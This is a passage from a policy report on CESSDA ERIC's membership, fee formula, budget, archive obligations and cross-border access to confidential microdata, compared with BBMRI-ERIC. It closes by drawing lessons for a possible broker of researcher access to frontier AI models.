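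In June 2023 CESSDA's members were 16 EU states and six other countries: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The EU states had enough votes for a two-thirds decision, but they needed one of the other six to attend to reach the required attendance of 17. By the end of 2025 Lithuania had joined and Serbia had left, so there were 17 EU states and five others. The EU states could now meet alone and change anything that two thirds of the members can change. This is only a theoretical possibility, since delegates who run or fund data archives have little reason to split along EU lines. The vote to admit Switzerland, for example, was unanimous.

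### Leaving and being expelled

A country that joins CESSDA must stay for at least four years, which gives the hub some certainty about its income. After that it can leave with six months' notice. A member of the European Social Survey must give at least 24 months' notice and can leave only at the end of one of the survey's two-year rounds. The survey's rules are probably stricter because a country that left mid-round would leave a gap in the data, whereas CESSDA's catalogue in Bergen can keep working without one of its archives.

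Denmark is the only founding member no longer on the list. Its data archive had taken part since 1976, as the archive's staff told CESSDA (2020), and by 2020 it was part of the Danish National Archives. CESSDA's annual report for 2022 still names Denmark as a member that December, with a government agency representing it and an archive doing the work. The June 2023 list and the annual report for that year leave Denmark out, and the lists do not give a reason. Denmark had been in the ERIC since 2017, so the four-year minimum no longer bound it, and if it left by choice it must have given notice by the end of 2022. Wolff-Boenisch's slides from November 2024 still include Denmark, with 23 names under a heading that gives the number as 22.

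On 27 November 2025 the General Assembly ended Serbia's membership under Article 6 of the statutes, which allows expulsion by a two-thirds vote. CESSDA says that Serbia had not met the obligations of membership and that there had been no regular exchange between Serbia and the rest of the consortium. The Assembly called the decision a loss for Serbian researchers and offered to keep in contact so that Serbia could return when conditions improved.

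CESSDA had 23 members on that day, including Lithuania and Serbia. At least 18 had to be present, and at least 12 had to vote for expulsion. In CLARIN ERIC, expelling Serbia would have required a unanimous vote, not counting Serbia or abstentions, so a single vote against would have blocked it. The European Social Survey also requires a two-thirds majority for expulsion, but only allows it for a serious breach of the statutes, or for missing two consecutive survey rounds or two consecutive years of payments. The member can defend itself, and a simple majority can instead suspend its vote and let it stay on as an observer until it has fixed the problem.

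CESSDA's rule makes the threat of expulsion credible, because a few friendly governments cannot protect a member that does not do its part. But if CESSDA expels a member, it loses the country's fee and its formal tie with the country's archive, and the researchers who depended on that archive had no say in the member's failure.

Departures and arrivals have roughly balanced. CESSDA had 22 members and one observer at the end of 2022. In the first half of 2023, Denmark left and Switzerland went from observer to member, so CESSDA had 22 members and no observer. Lithuania joined on 17 June 2025, raising the number to 23, and Serbia's expulsion that November brought it back to 22. The Dutch archive DANS published a figure of 23 in January 2026, which apparently still included Serbia. That month, CESSDA's own website gave 23 member countries in the text and 22 in the counter below it.

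Of the 22 members, 17 are EU states: Austria, Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The other five are Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Spain and Poland are the largest EU countries that are not members. Poland is a partner, but Spain was not among the partners in 2024.

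### The United Kingdom after leaving the EU

The United Kingdom joined CESSDA as an EU state and remained a member after leaving the EU in 2020. It did not have to apply again, because the regulation and the statutes admit both EU and non-EU countries. The UK Data Service is still the British Service Provider, and British delegates still vote in the General Assembly.

An ERIC's seat is less secure than its membership, since Article 8 allows a seat only in an EU state or an associated country. Two ERICs had their seats in the United Kingdom: Instruct-ERIC, in Oxford, and the European Social Survey, headquartered at City University London. Instruct-ERIC's founding decision provided for a move. Under the survey's statutes, the seat moves to Norway if the United Kingdom becomes a "third country" within the meaning of the ERIC Regulation.

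That clause makes sense only if it refers to a country that is neither in the EU nor associated with its research programme. The regulation defines a third country as any state that is not an EU member, so read literally, the clause should have moved the seat as soon as the United Kingdom left the EU. But Norway is also a third country by that definition, so the move would have been pointless. The members seem to have understood the clause in the narrower sense, since the statutes of February 2024 still place the seat in the United Kingdom, which the Commission already counted as an associated country in 2023.

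A country outside the EU can therefore host an ERIC's seat only while it is associated with the EU research programme. If the United Kingdom's association lapsed, the European Social Survey would have to move its seat, although the UK could remain a member. The same condition applies to Norway, which hosts CESSDA's seat in Bergen.

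## Who pays: fees, tax exemption and liability

A country that joins CESSDA funds its own archive and pays a yearly fee towards the hub in Bergen. Annex 3 of CESSDA's statutes sets out how the members calculate that fee.

### The fee formula

The members first agree on the total they need to raise for the year. Norway, as the host country, and Germany each pay a fixed sum. The other countries share what is left in proportion to their gross domestic product (GDP):

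*fee = (total − Norway's sum − Germany's sum) × the country's GDP ÷ the combined GDP of the countries sharing the rest*

In 2016, for example, the last full year of the Norwegian company that preceded the ERIC, countries paid a total of €1,932,737. Norway paid €800,000 and Germany €750,000, together about 80%. The other countries paid the remaining €382,737, at a rate of about €0.038 per million dollars of GDP. Austria paid €16,478, and the United Kingdom, whose economy was nearly seven times as large, paid €111,096.

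Norway and Germany paid far more than the size of their economies alone would have required. Norway's economy is about as large as Austria's, so at the common rate Norway would have paid less than €20,000. Germany would have paid roughly €150,000, a fifth of its actual contribution.

Under this formula, a country's fee also depends on who else is a member. If the United Kingdom had left and the total had stayed the same, covering its €111,096 would have raised the remaining countries' fees by about 41%, bringing Austria's to about €23,200. A new member has the opposite effect, which gives existing members a financial reason to welcome large countries such as Spain or Poland.

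Some ERICs add a flat fee to the share based on GDP, for example €20,000 for a small country and €25,000 for one with at least three million inhabitants. Under that rule, Austria's flat fee alone would exceed its entire 2016 payment to CESSDA. CESSDA's formula makes joining cheap, but it leaves the hub reliant on the two countries that pay fixed sums.

### Equal votes and unequal payments

Each member has one vote, so Norway and Germany together have two of the 22 votes and cannot block even a two-thirds decision without other members' support. The countries that pay least can therefore outvote those that pay most of the hub's costs.

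In return, Norway gets jobs in Bergen and recovers part of the money as tax. The hub paid €80,796 in employer's tax in 2024, according to the accounts in CESSDA's annual report for that year, and its employees also pay Norwegian income tax.

The host, Norway, has influence mainly because it might leave or pay less. In 2016, replacing its €800,000 would have required tripling the other members' fees, which would have raised Austria's to about €51,000. Norway's departure would also force the hub to move, because the seat of an ERIC must be in a member country. No other member's departure would be as disruptive, so the other delegates have reason to take Norway's wishes seriously whatever the vote count.

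The statutes limit how the large contributors can use this influence. Raising the fees takes a two-thirds vote, so Norway and Germany cannot shift costs to the smaller members without persuading most of them. The hub must also publish its accounts, so anyone can check how much it received and spent. However, the accounts combine all members' contributions into one figure, so they do not show how much Norway and Germany pay now.

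Annex 3 provided for a cut in Germany's cash payment, and members' total contributions fell from €1,920,954 in 2019 to €1,511,365 in 2020, according to CESSDA's annual report for 2020. The General Assembly discussed the fee formula that year. The total had recovered to €1,882,678 by 2022 and was €1,990,959 in 2024.

If Norway still pays €800,000, the whole drop in 2020 came from Germany, and Germany has not raised its payment since, then the other members together paid about €850,000 in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2016. Individual fees may not have doubled, because several countries have joined since 2016. On the same assumptions, Norway's share of all contributions would still be about 40%.

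### The budget and the reserve

The hub's income and spending, in millions of euros, developed as follows.

| Year | Income | Expenses | Reserve at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.26 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
| 2020 | 1.74 | 1.67 | 0.61 |
| 2022 | 1.88 | 1.44 | 0.61 |
| 2023 | 1.89 | 1.64 | 0.85 |
| 2024 | 1.99 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 2025 | 2.12 | 1.34 | 2.36 |

Between 2016 and 2025, income rose by about 10%, while prices in the euro area rose by more than a quarter. The members are therefore paying less in real terms for a hub that serves more countries.

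The ERIC Regulation requires an ERIC's budgeted revenue and expenditure to balance, but it does not oblige CESSDA's hub to spend everything it receives. In 2024 and 2025 the hub had more than a third of its income left over each year. In 2019 it had spent about €530,000 more than it took in, and its reserve must have fallen below €200,000 by the end of 2021, because a surplus of €436,215 in 2022 only brought it back to €605,099. That experience probably explains some of the hub's later caution.

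Part of the improvement in 2022 came from an accounting error. In 2021 and 2022, the hub did not record all the costs of common tasks, such as maintaining the shared software. It corrected this in 2023 with a charge of €300,222, according to CESSDA's report for 2023. Without the correction, spending in 2023 would have been about €1.34 million, almost the same as in 2025.

The reserve makes the hub less dependent on any single member. At the 2025 rate of spending, it would cover about 21 months without income. If Norway had withheld €800,000 that year, the remaining income would have covered nearly all of the hub's expenses. But the hub built the reserve by doing less than its fees would pay for, and members may eventually ask for lower fees or more services. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted what CESSDA calls a "biannual" budget, which probably covers both years of the 2026–2027 work plan.

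### The hub beside a national archive

Members paid the hub less than €100,000 each on average in 2025, though the amounts varied widely. The hub, which links the archives, employed nine full-time equivalents in 2024, at an average cost of about €80,000 each. At that rate, the hub's entire 2025 spending would pay for about 17 people. GESIS, the German Service Provider, is many times larger, with several hundred employees, but not all of them work in the archive, since GESIS also conducts surveys and does its own research.

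Before adjusting for inflation, the hub's 2025 income was about a third of the €6 million a year that ESFRI had expected a rebuilt CESSDA to cost. It was lower because data management and user support were left to the national archives.

ICOS, an ERIC that measures greenhouse gases, has a larger centre because it runs shared laboratories and a data portal as well as an office. ICOS (2022) reported that its head office, data portal and central facilities cost €8.6 million in 2021, out of more than €30 million for the whole infrastructure. National networks of measuring stations account for most of the rest. According to ICOS (2026), almost 70% of the €4.1 million it received in 2025 went to the central facilities and the data portal, leaving about €1.2 million for the head office in Helsinki. The office is about the same size as CESSDA's hub, although their networks do very different work.

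The hub also spends some of its budget on work by others. In 2020 it managed ten common tasks under its annual work plan, and at the end of that year it still owed €166,573 in project grants, down from €811,524 a year earlier. The archives do much of this common work, so some of a country's fee can come back to its own archive.

### Money from EU projects

Grants made up about 15% of the hub's income in 2019 and about 13% in 2020. The share is harder to work out from recent accounts. All income reported for 2024 came from members, but EU projects also paid €99,226 towards salaries, which the hub deducted from its salary costs instead of counting as income.

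If added back, this money would make up about 5% of the hub's income. It matters more for staffing, because EU projects covered about 14% of salary costs in 2024 and 22% in 2023. Without these projects, the hub could keep its catalogue running but would have to find other money for some of its staff or let them go.

The hub sometimes administers sums much larger than its own income. In 2020 it was working on six EU-funded projects and coordinated one of them, the Social Sciences and Humanities Open Cloud, which had a budget of €14.5 million. That was more than eight times the hub's income for the year. Most of the money presumably went to the partner institutions, since the hub recorded only €233,265 in grants.

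The EU pays part of its grants in advance. At the end of 2024 the hub held €722,448 in prepayments, about a third of its bank balance, which it recorded as a debt because it had not yet done the work. An institution may also have to return money it has already spent if an auditor rejects the costs.

The bigger problem is that projects end. Three of CESSDA's projects finished in 2025, and four new ones were due to start in January 2026. A programmer hired for a project may have to leave when it ends, even if the archives have come to rely on the software they wrote. The European Commission's 2023 review found that most networked ERICs depend on project grants. Few member governments include new technology in their long-term commitments, so an ERIC often has to win a grant before it can modernise.

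### Value-added tax and purchasing

A company that pays value-added tax (VAT) on its purchases can normally deduct it from the VAT it collects from its customers. A research body that gives its services away collects no VAT from users, so it bears the tax itself. International organisations are often exempt, and the ERIC Regulation extends this exemption to ERICs.

The exemption encourages governments to invest in facilities abroad. Without it, if Germany helped fund a €100 million instrument in Sweden, Swedish VAT of 25% would add €25 million, and some of the German money would go to the Swedish treasury. For CESSDA the amounts are small. The hub's expenses other than staff were €576,813 in 2025, so Norwegian VAT, also 25%, would have added at most about €144,000.

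The members set the limits and conditions of the exemption in an agreement among themselves. The exemption usually covers only goods and services that the ERIC itself buys and pays for in full. If the Austrian archive buys a server for its CESSDA work, the archive is the customer and pays VAT. The EU's VAT Committee, in which national tax authorities advise the Commission, concluded almost unanimously in 2014 that such a purchase could be exempt only if the institution made it in the name and on behalf of the ERIC.

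For a network, the exemption therefore mainly benefits the central office. Many ERICs do not use it for purchases outside the host country, because the procedures are complicated. Tax offices do not always understand which activities belong to an ERIC, and the Commission thought clearer descriptions of those activities would help.

CESSDA pays no corporation tax because Norwegian tax law exempts non-profit organisations. The ERIC Regulation does not mention profits tax, so an ERIC with its seat in another country would have to check that country's law.

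The regulation gives ERICs more leeway in purchasing. EU law requires public bodies to advertise their larger contracts and follow fixed procedures for awarding them, but an ERIC can adopt its own rules as long as these respect transparency, non-discrimination and competition. The Commission considers this an advantage for ERICs in physics and astronomy, which need prototypes that no supplier yet sells and whose members want contracts for their own industries. When the national archives buy for themselves, they remain subject to their own countries' procurement law.

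### Selling services

An ERIC must carry out its main task on a non-economic basis. It may sell some services if they are closely related to that task and do not endanger it. For example, CESSDA could train a market research firm's staff in documenting survey data. It would have to record the costs and revenue of the training separately and charge the market price, or its full costs plus a reasonable margin if no market price existed. Otherwise a publicly funded body could undercut private training companies.

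The regulation sets no percentage for these "limited economic activities". Its preamble says only that an ERIC should devote most of its resources to its main task. In its first review in 2014, the Commission listed the boundary between economic and non-economic work as an open question (Ryan, 2023, *Research Infrastructures with European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) status*). In 2023 the Commission was still promising better guidance.

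Companies also usually prefer to pay for access and keep the results to themselves, while ERICs generally choose users by the quality of their proposals and expect open results. Few ERICs can afford staff to negotiate with industry. An ERIC that relied on selling access would risk losing both its tax exemption and its legal status, and it could not know in advance how much selling would be too much. CESSDA avoids this problem, since members supplied all the income it reported for 2024.

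### Debts and insurance

An ERIC is liable for its own debts. Unless the statutes provide otherwise, its members' liability is limited to the contributions they have made. If the hub lost a lawsuit, a creditor could not ask Austria for more money, but Austria's earlier payments would be at risk with the rest of the hub's assets. The EU is not liable for an ERIC's debts.

The members can accept a higher fixed liability or an unlimited one. If they do not accept unlimited liability, the ERIC must take out insurance against the risks specific to building and operating its infrastructure. Without insurance, the ERIC might be unable to pay outsiders it had harmed, and its members might owe them nothing.

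At the end of 2025 the hub had assets of €3.34 million and debts of €0.98 million, so it could have paid an unexpected claim of €2 million without help. The hub is unlikely to cause damage on that scale, because it holds mostly metadata and the national archives are responsible for their own microdata. A model access broker that held developers' trade secrets would find insurance harder to get and much more expensive.

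The hub also faces a currency risk because members and the EU pay in euros, while the staff in Bergen earn Norwegian kroner. In 2020 the hub made a surplus of €75,339, but exchange rate changes reduced its reserve by €80,688, so the reserve ended the year slightly smaller.

### Staff and contributions in kind

Because national law governs employment, the hub must provide its staff in Bergen with an occupational pension under Norwegian rules. In 2020 it had one person on secondment in Essex, where the UK Data Service has its main base. In 2023 it spent €180,738 on hired labour, recorded separately from salary costs.

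The Commission reported that differences in pay, pensions and working conditions make recruitment harder for ERICs and add work for their small head offices. Only a few ERICs offer their staff RESAVER, a shared European pension fund for research institutions. The Commission would like ERIC staff to have conditions similar to those at the EU's joint undertakings, where staff have a common status wherever they work.

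Members can also contribute in kind, by supplying equipment, software or staff time instead of money. This lets a research ministry spend its budget at home, which may be easier to defend in a national parliament than a transfer to Bergen. But the members must agree on what each contribution is worth. A year of a programmer's time costs more in Switzerland than in Slovakia, and a country could overvalue software that the others did not need. A programmer contributed in kind also remains an employee of the national institution, so the hub's director cannot simply reassign them.

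Contributions in kind also complicate VAT. A national institution that buys equipment for an ERIC loses the exemption unless it buys in the ERIC's name. If it does, the ERIC becomes the buyer, and the members have to settle who owns the equipment and who pays for repairs. A cash payment to the hub avoids these questions, but the government gives up control over how its money is spent.

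## What the hub can require of national archives, and how data cross borders

Each country pays for its own archive, so the hub cannot enforce a standard by threatening to cut an archive's funding. Its influence depends on the statutes, the agreements that the archives sign, and the General Assembly's willingness to act when a country ignores them. These rules cover how an archive describes, lists and preserves its data. The data's owner and national law still determine who may use a particular file.

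### The chain of obligation

Under CESSDA's statutes, each member designates an archive as its Service Provider, and the General Assembly approves the choice. The archive then signs a service level agreement, a contract that sets out the services it must supply. Every two or three years, CESSDA assesses whether the archive is meeting its obligations, most of which come from Annex 2 of the statutes.

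The country is accountable to the other members under the statutes, and its archive is accountable to CESSDA ERIC under its agreement. If an archive falls short, the hub can remind it of the agreement, offer help and inform the Assembly. It cannot appoint a different archive, because the member chooses the archive. The Assembly can expel the country, as it did with Serbia, partly over unmet Annex 2 duties, according to CESSDA. But expulsion makes sense only when the archive was already contributing little.

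CESSDA is more patient with archives that are working toward certification. The statutes require Service Providers to follow an international reference model for long-term digital archives, and CESSDA has chosen CoreTrustSeal, a certificate for data repositories, as the standard they must meet. By the end of 2025, more than half of them had the certificate and many others were working on their applications. According to CESSDA, the French archive, Progedo, obtained it in September 2026, after the Italian archive.

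A working group of archive staff helps the rest. Its members read each other's draft applications and write evidence that several archives can reuse. The programme's poster, which CESSDA (2026) published in February, lists contributors from the Finnish, Dutch, Slovenian, French and Swedish archives. More than eight years after the Commission set up the ERIC, the certificate still works more like a long-term goal than a condition of membership. This is probably unavoidable, because preparing an application takes staff time that only the archive's own government can pay for.

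### What the duties give a user

Annex 2 requires archives to use a shared metadata standard, which in practice is the format of the Data Documentation Initiative (DDI). This format has a fixed field for each piece of information about a survey, such as the sampling method or the interview dates. Archives must fill some of these fields with terms from common lists. A user can then filter Finnish and Greek surveys by interview method, which would not be possible if each archive described a telephone interview in its own words.

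The archives must also let the hub harvest their metadata, which means the hub's software copies each archive's descriptions of its data into the joint catalogue. Users then need one search instead of more than twenty. Under CESSDA's data access policy (2022), a description should stay online even after the archive withdraws the data, so someone checking an old article can still find out which survey its author used. Each description must carry a persistent identifier, a code that still leads to the record if its web address changes. CESSDA also offers the descriptions to other catalogues, so a user may find a survey without visiting CESSDA's website.

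The common login should let a user sign in to several services with one account. Work on this duty seems less advanced than work on harvesting. In 2025 the hub and its partners added such a login to a pilot for the European Open Science Cloud, an EU initiative that connects research data services. A login only establishes who the user is, so the user still needs permission to open a restricted file.

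The trusted-repository rules benefit users mainly in the long run. A certified archive has shown outside reviewers how it keeps files readable, who is responsible for them and what would happen if its funding ended. A student who downloads a survey today will hardly notice this, but these arrangements make it more likely that another student can open the same file in thirty years.

The policy is much stricter about metadata than about data. Archives "are required to offer their metadata for harvesting", although CESSDA allows exceptions for old records that would take a lot of work to upgrade. Publicly funded data "should" be available to anyone, regardless of nationality or purpose, unless a known requirement prevents it. Its examples are personal data, contracts, intellectual property, national security and commercial sensitivity. For these, it refers to Article 14 of the statutes, including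 the exception in Article 14(6).

CESSDA calls the data owner "the final arbiter of access conditions". The owner is whoever holds the rights to the data, for example a university or a ministry that commissioned the survey. An archive must have an agreement with the owner for each data collection and must keep to it even if the hub wants the data to be more open.

The General Assembly approved the current policy in June 2022. It has eight principles, down from fourteen in the 2016 version, and gives archives more freedom over licences so that they can follow their own countries' laws and practices. CESSDA said it revised the policy partly because new Service Providers had joined. Some of them might have been unable to follow a stricter policy.

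### The size and use of the catalogue

By May 2026, CORE, which gathers research records from many repositories, had collected 39,314 records from CESSDA's catalogue. According to CESSDA (2026), the national archives held more than 41,000 "primary digital objects", including datasets, in 2024. The two figures count different things, but they suggest the catalogue lists a large part of what the archives hold.

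Across CESSDA's whole network, the number of registered users rose by 20% between 2020 and 2024, to 459,000, and data deliveries more than tripled. Website visits reached nearly 10 million a year. These network-wide totals do not show how much the joint catalogue contributes, since someone who goes straight to the Finnish archive's website counts the same as someone who arrives through the catalogue.

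The number of registered users is also a loose measure. CESSDA recommends that archives register people who download data, but accepts that some files can be downloaded without registration. The total therefore misses some users, and it may include people who registered years ago and never came back. Growth rates need similar caution, since CESSDA's annual report puts the increase in stored objects between 2020 and 2024 at 26%, while its news item about the same period puts it at 36%.

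Version 4 of the catalogue, released in 2025, added collections on child wellbeing, infectious diseases and migration. A separate tool, the European Question Bank, went live on 6 March 2026 with more than 5,000 survey questions. It should help researchers find surveys from different countries with nearly the same questions. The archivists at Louvain-la-Neuve wanted to compare lists for the same purpose in 1977. Under the 2022 policy, archives must offer their metadata to the question bank, among other services. But apart from the Swiss archive that runs it, only the Croatian, Slovenian and Swedish archives had joined by the time of CESSDA's latest annual report.

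### Requesting an open survey file

Suppose the sociologist in Lisbon who wants to know how losing a job affects trust in government starts with Germany. The sociologist searches the joint catalogue, probably in English, because CESSDA's thesaurus links equivalent social science terms across fifteen languages but not Portuguese.

The catalogue record for a German survey gives its topic, years, sampling method and access conditions, and links to GESIS in Cologne. The sociologist registers there, accepts the terms of use and downloads the file, so the data cross the border as an ordinary copy.

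When the survey's owner deposited the data, it agreed that researchers could use them after registering, so GESIS did not make a new decision about this request. If the owner had reserved the right to approve each user, GESIS would have had to ask, and the hub could not have overruled a refusal. Terms can also differ by purpose, so an archive may have to turn away a company that wants to use the same file for profit.

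For a file like this, the hub's catalogue helps a great deal. Without it, the sociologist would need to know that GESIS exists and search its website, then do the same for the archive in every other country in the comparison. But the hub does not make the surveys comparable or translate a German codebook.

### Requesting confidential microdata

The request becomes harder if the sociologist wants to know whether people lose trust when unemployment rises in their own district. Someone's district, age and occupation together may identify them, even without a name. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation then applies, along with any additional national law, so the archive cannot simply send the file abroad.

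Archives usually handle such data in a secure environment, where the researcher works on the archive's computers and can see the data but not copy them. Staff check every table or graph before it leaves, in case it reveals something about an individual. In the strictest version, the researcher must work in a safe room, a supervised office with no phones or laptops. Someone in Lisbon might have to fly to Cologne for each round of analysis.

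A remote safe room shortens the researcher's journey. The German archive places a terminal in a British archive's safe room, and a researcher in Britain uses it to work on the German system while the data stay on the server in Germany. *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects* (Wiltshire, Voronin and Lichtwardt, 2022) describes how GESIS and the UK Data Service tried this on 1 April 2022 with one researcher in each direction.

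| | From Britain to German data | From Germany to British data |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's institution | University of Essex | German Cancer Research Centre, Heidelberg |
| Data | ALLBUS, 1980–2018, with sensitive regional data | British birth cohort studies, with detailed geographical data |
| Research topic | Wage growth among low and middle earners | Regional differences in vaccine hesitancy |
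| Who approved the project | The research data centre responsible for ALLBUS | The data access committee of the Centre for Longitudinal Studies in the UK |
| Contract | Data use agreement with GESIS | User agreement, countersigned by the researcher's institution |
| Further condition | None reported | Accreditation as a researcher, which includes training |

Both researchers logged in, ran their first analyses and submitted results for checking. But they had an easier time than an ordinary applicant would, because both had long experience with secure data and IT staff from both archives stood by all day. Even so, confirming the Heidelberg researcher's British accreditation took some effort, and the Essex researcher found that GESIS took a very long time to release results.

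In each direction, the institution responsible for the data approved the researcher's project, the researcher signed the data holder's own contract, and each archive applied its own checks to the results. The hub made none of these decisions, but it helped substantially by coordinating the Social Sciences and Humanities Open Cloud (SSHOC), the EU-funded project that included the test and that two Service Providers used to build the connection.

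The connection was first used outside the tests in September 2022, when two Oxford researchers went to the UK Data Service in Essex to work on data in Cologne, according to Wiltshire. It had three terminals, in Essex, Cologne and Mannheim. Oxford researchers have since come regularly to analyse the ALLBUS and CILS4EU surveys, according to GESIS's *News from the Secure Data Center in Cologne*. They still have to travel to Essex, but no longer to Germany.

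### What the cross-border projects achieved

SSHOC built on Data without Boundaries, the EU project on official microdata, which had already linked the British archive's secure centre to confidential German employment data. That project concluded that a European network of such links was technically, organisationally and legally achievable, according to CORDIS. The Commission did not follow this up, as Silberman (2024), in *Towards a European Infrastructure of RDCs*, points out. (An RDC is a research data centre, which gives researchers controlled access to confidential data.)

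Several centres then started the International Data Access Network (IDAN) in 2018 with their own money. Researchers would like to work from their own university, under one set of procedures, and combine data from several countries. The IDAN partners judged that arranging this would take too long and chose "quick wins" instead. Each centre would host the others' terminals in its safe room and sign bilateral contracts with them, but would still approve researchers and check results under its own rules.

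By October 2024 the network had finished access points at four centres in three countries: the French centre for secure data access (CASD), GESIS, the UK Data Service and the research data centre of the German Federal Employment Agency at its Institute for Employment Research (IAB). GESIS has safe rooms in both Cologne and Mannheim, so there were five sites. Silberman describes how the arrangements at each centre changed.

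| Centre | Before IDAN | By October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IAB, Nuremberg | Access on site, or remotely within Germany | Researchers can also use partners' safe rooms |
| UK Data Service, Essex | Access on site, or remotely within the UK | Researchers can also use partners' safe rooms |
| GESIS, Cologne and Mannheim | Access on site only | Researchers can also use partners' safe rooms |
| CASD, Paris | Remote access from abroad already possible | Has a safe room for partners' terminals |
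| CBS, the Dutch statistical office | Remote access from abroad already possible | Does not host terminals, which are outside its mandate |
| ONS, the British statistical office | No cross-border access through IDAN | Still setting up remote access within the UK |

Researchers abroad still have a limited choice of data. UK Data Service's *International Data Access Network (IDAN)* lists 43 controlled British datasets available in the German and French safe rooms. All come from five long-running studies that follow the same people, and most add details such as where the participants live. Two research institutes made the first of them available in February 2022, and the service's application guide for researchers abroad excludes ONS data. So the list depends on which owners agreed to foreign access, and installing more terminals would not by itself add to it.

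There is less evidence on how many people use the network. CASD had 1,956 active user accounts in May 2025 and offered 655 data sources (CASD 2025). FDZ, the IAB centre, reports 1,433 users in 663 projects in the second half of that year. These totals include domestic users, so they give only an upper limit on cross-border use. Silberman estimated that about 20% of CASD's access points served users across borders, though some of these links existed before IDAN.

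Visiting a safe room is still inconvenient. According to CASD's *European Network*, users of its safe room near Paris must book in advance and may not take notes or use a phone there. The IAB requires users to send their program files three working days ahead. Wolff-Boenisch (2025), in *Introducing the opportunities and challenges of sensitive data in the social sciences*, notes that researchers abroad must also pay to travel to a safe room and need a link with a university in the country that holds the data. A remote terminal reduces the travel cost but not the need for a university link.

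IDAN's method would also be hard to extend to many countries, because centres sign contracts in pairs. If each pair needs only one contract, four centres need six contracts, and 22 centres, one in each CESSDA member country, would need 231. A common organisation could in principle replace these with a single agreement that every centre signs, but CESSDA ERIC cannot require this. The IAB centre, CASD and the statistical offices are not Service Providers, so Annex 2 does not bind them.

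Wolff-Boenisch says that national archives can handle data they can sufficiently anonymise, but often lack the infrastructure for sensitive data. Secure environments cost money and need trained staff, who are scarce. An archive must also check whether survey participants consented to further research and whether it may move the data to another institution's system.

Researchers cannot merge data from two countries through safe-room terminals, because each terminal connects to a separate system. CASD's *French and German data in the same secure environment* describes a pilot agreement, signed by CASD and the IAB, to put French and German data into one secure environment. Both sides must first approve each project under their own procedures. The two centres had earlier compared a French and a German employment dataset in detail to see which variables were comparable.

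GESIS and the UK Data Service have tested another solution, placing data in a secure environment run by a third party, the Dutch system SANE. The GESIS test ran from September to November 2025, while the British one was still under way when CESSDA wrote its report for 2025. An archive that cannot afford its own secure environment could rent space in such a system if the data's owner and national law allow the data to leave the archive. The Hungarian archive, which has no secure environment, took part to find out what it would need.

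The people who run the secure centres also continue to cooperate. UK Data Service's *International Secure Data Facility Professionals Network (ISDFPN)* lists regular meetings. The fourteenth is planned for 9 December 2026 and includes a session on tools for sharing access across borders. These contacts build trust, which Silberman counts among IDAN's results, but they do not require any centre to open its data.

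### The proposed European Research Area Act

CESSDA can require archives to look after data, but has no power to make researchers deposit them. Funders, journals and governments can require deposit, and an EU regulation could do so in all member states at once. On 2 December 2026 the European Commission proposed a European Research Area Act, the first proposed EU regulation devoted to the single market for research and innovation, according to *ERA Act proposal* (2026) by EU-LIFE, an alliance of independent research institutes.

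Much of the public discussion of the proposed ERA Act has concerned academic freedom. Maassen and Palmowski (2026), in *The EU's ERA Act will protect research freedom*, explain that public authorities could no longer require political approval for research questions. The proposal would also introduce multi-year national research plans, but no binding spending targets. Before the proposal, the European Commission's *ERA Act* had also listed wider use of open science and stronger research infrastructures among the aims.

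The deposit of data in trusted repositories and access to infrastructures in other countries are the important matters for CESSDA. A binding duty to deposit publicly funded data in a trusted repository would probably bring the archives many more files. It would also make CoreTrustSeal, or whatever test the law adopted, much more valuable, because researchers might have to avoid an archive that did not pass. Governments would then have a stronger reason to pay for certification than CESSDA's statutes have given them, but they would also have to pay to store and document the additional data.

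A right to use infrastructures across borders could remove requirements that researchers have a link with a local university. It would do less for confidential microdata, since access would still depend on data protection law and on what survey participants had agreed to. Only rules that limited an owner's right to refuse access would change that.

The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, which may take years, and they may change it considerably. As an EU regulation, it would not apply directly in the five CESSDA members outside the EU, including Norway. Archives in the network might then work under different deposit rules.

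### Matching requests with biobanks

For some research material, a joint catalogue and a download link would not be enough. BBMRI-ERIC, which has its seat in Graz, Austria, links biobanks, which are collections of human samples such as blood, tissue and DNA, with the associated medical data. Unlike a survey file, a blood sample is used up as parts of it are given away, so a biobank has to choose between requests.

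BBMRI-ERIC matches researchers with biobanks that hold suitable samples. It has a directory of biobanks and an online tool, the Negotiator, through which a researcher can describe a project once and send the request to several biobanks. Each biobank discusses with the researcher whether it has suitable samples and on what terms it would release them. The samples stay in the biobank until it and the researcher agree.

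BBMRI-ERIC's access rules go further than CESSDA's in one respect. The *Statutes of the Biobanking and Biomolecular Resources Research Infrastructure* (2025) require each member to provide access to its partner biobanks under common standards and conditions. The members' assembly adopts the access procedure. A biobank becomes a partner by complying with a common charter, and a national office coordinates the partners in each country. But members must provide access only "within the applicable legal and ethical framework", so national law limits access here too.

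BBMRI-ERIC promises effective access to researchers from its member countries, while CESSDA's policy is to open publicly funded data to anyone, wherever they live, unless there is a reason not to. A country that stays out of BBMRI-ERIC may therefore put its researchers at a disadvantage, which gives governments a reason to join and pay.

A BBMRI-ERIC member loses its vote if it seriously fails in its obligations or owes a full year's contribution. The director-general can propose its exclusion, which needs the support of at least 75% of the other members, representing at least 75% of contributions. A few large contributors can therefore block an expulsion that the other members want. CESSDA's two-thirds rule does not depend on how much each country pays. *BBMRI ERIC Statutes* (2026), the July 2026 revision, keeps the same definition of a defaulting member.

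To judge how well the request system performs, one would need to know how many requests end with the delivery of samples, how long delivery takes and why the others fail. The statutes cannot provide this information. The number of requests alone is a poor measure, because sending one is easy and most of the work comes later. Before it releases any samples, a biobank may need an ethics committee's approval and a contract with the researcher's institution. A researcher who needs samples from five countries can send a single request but may still need five approvals.

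## What a frontier model access broker would have to do

Biobanks exist partly to supply researchers with samples, so BBMRI-ERIC only has to help the two sides find each other. Frontier model developers have no such purpose, so a broker would also have to choose researchers, agree on how deep their access goes, give them a secure place to work, handle secrets and dangerous findings, settle who may publish what, and find money for computing. Each developer now settles these matters itself with a few organisations it has picked.

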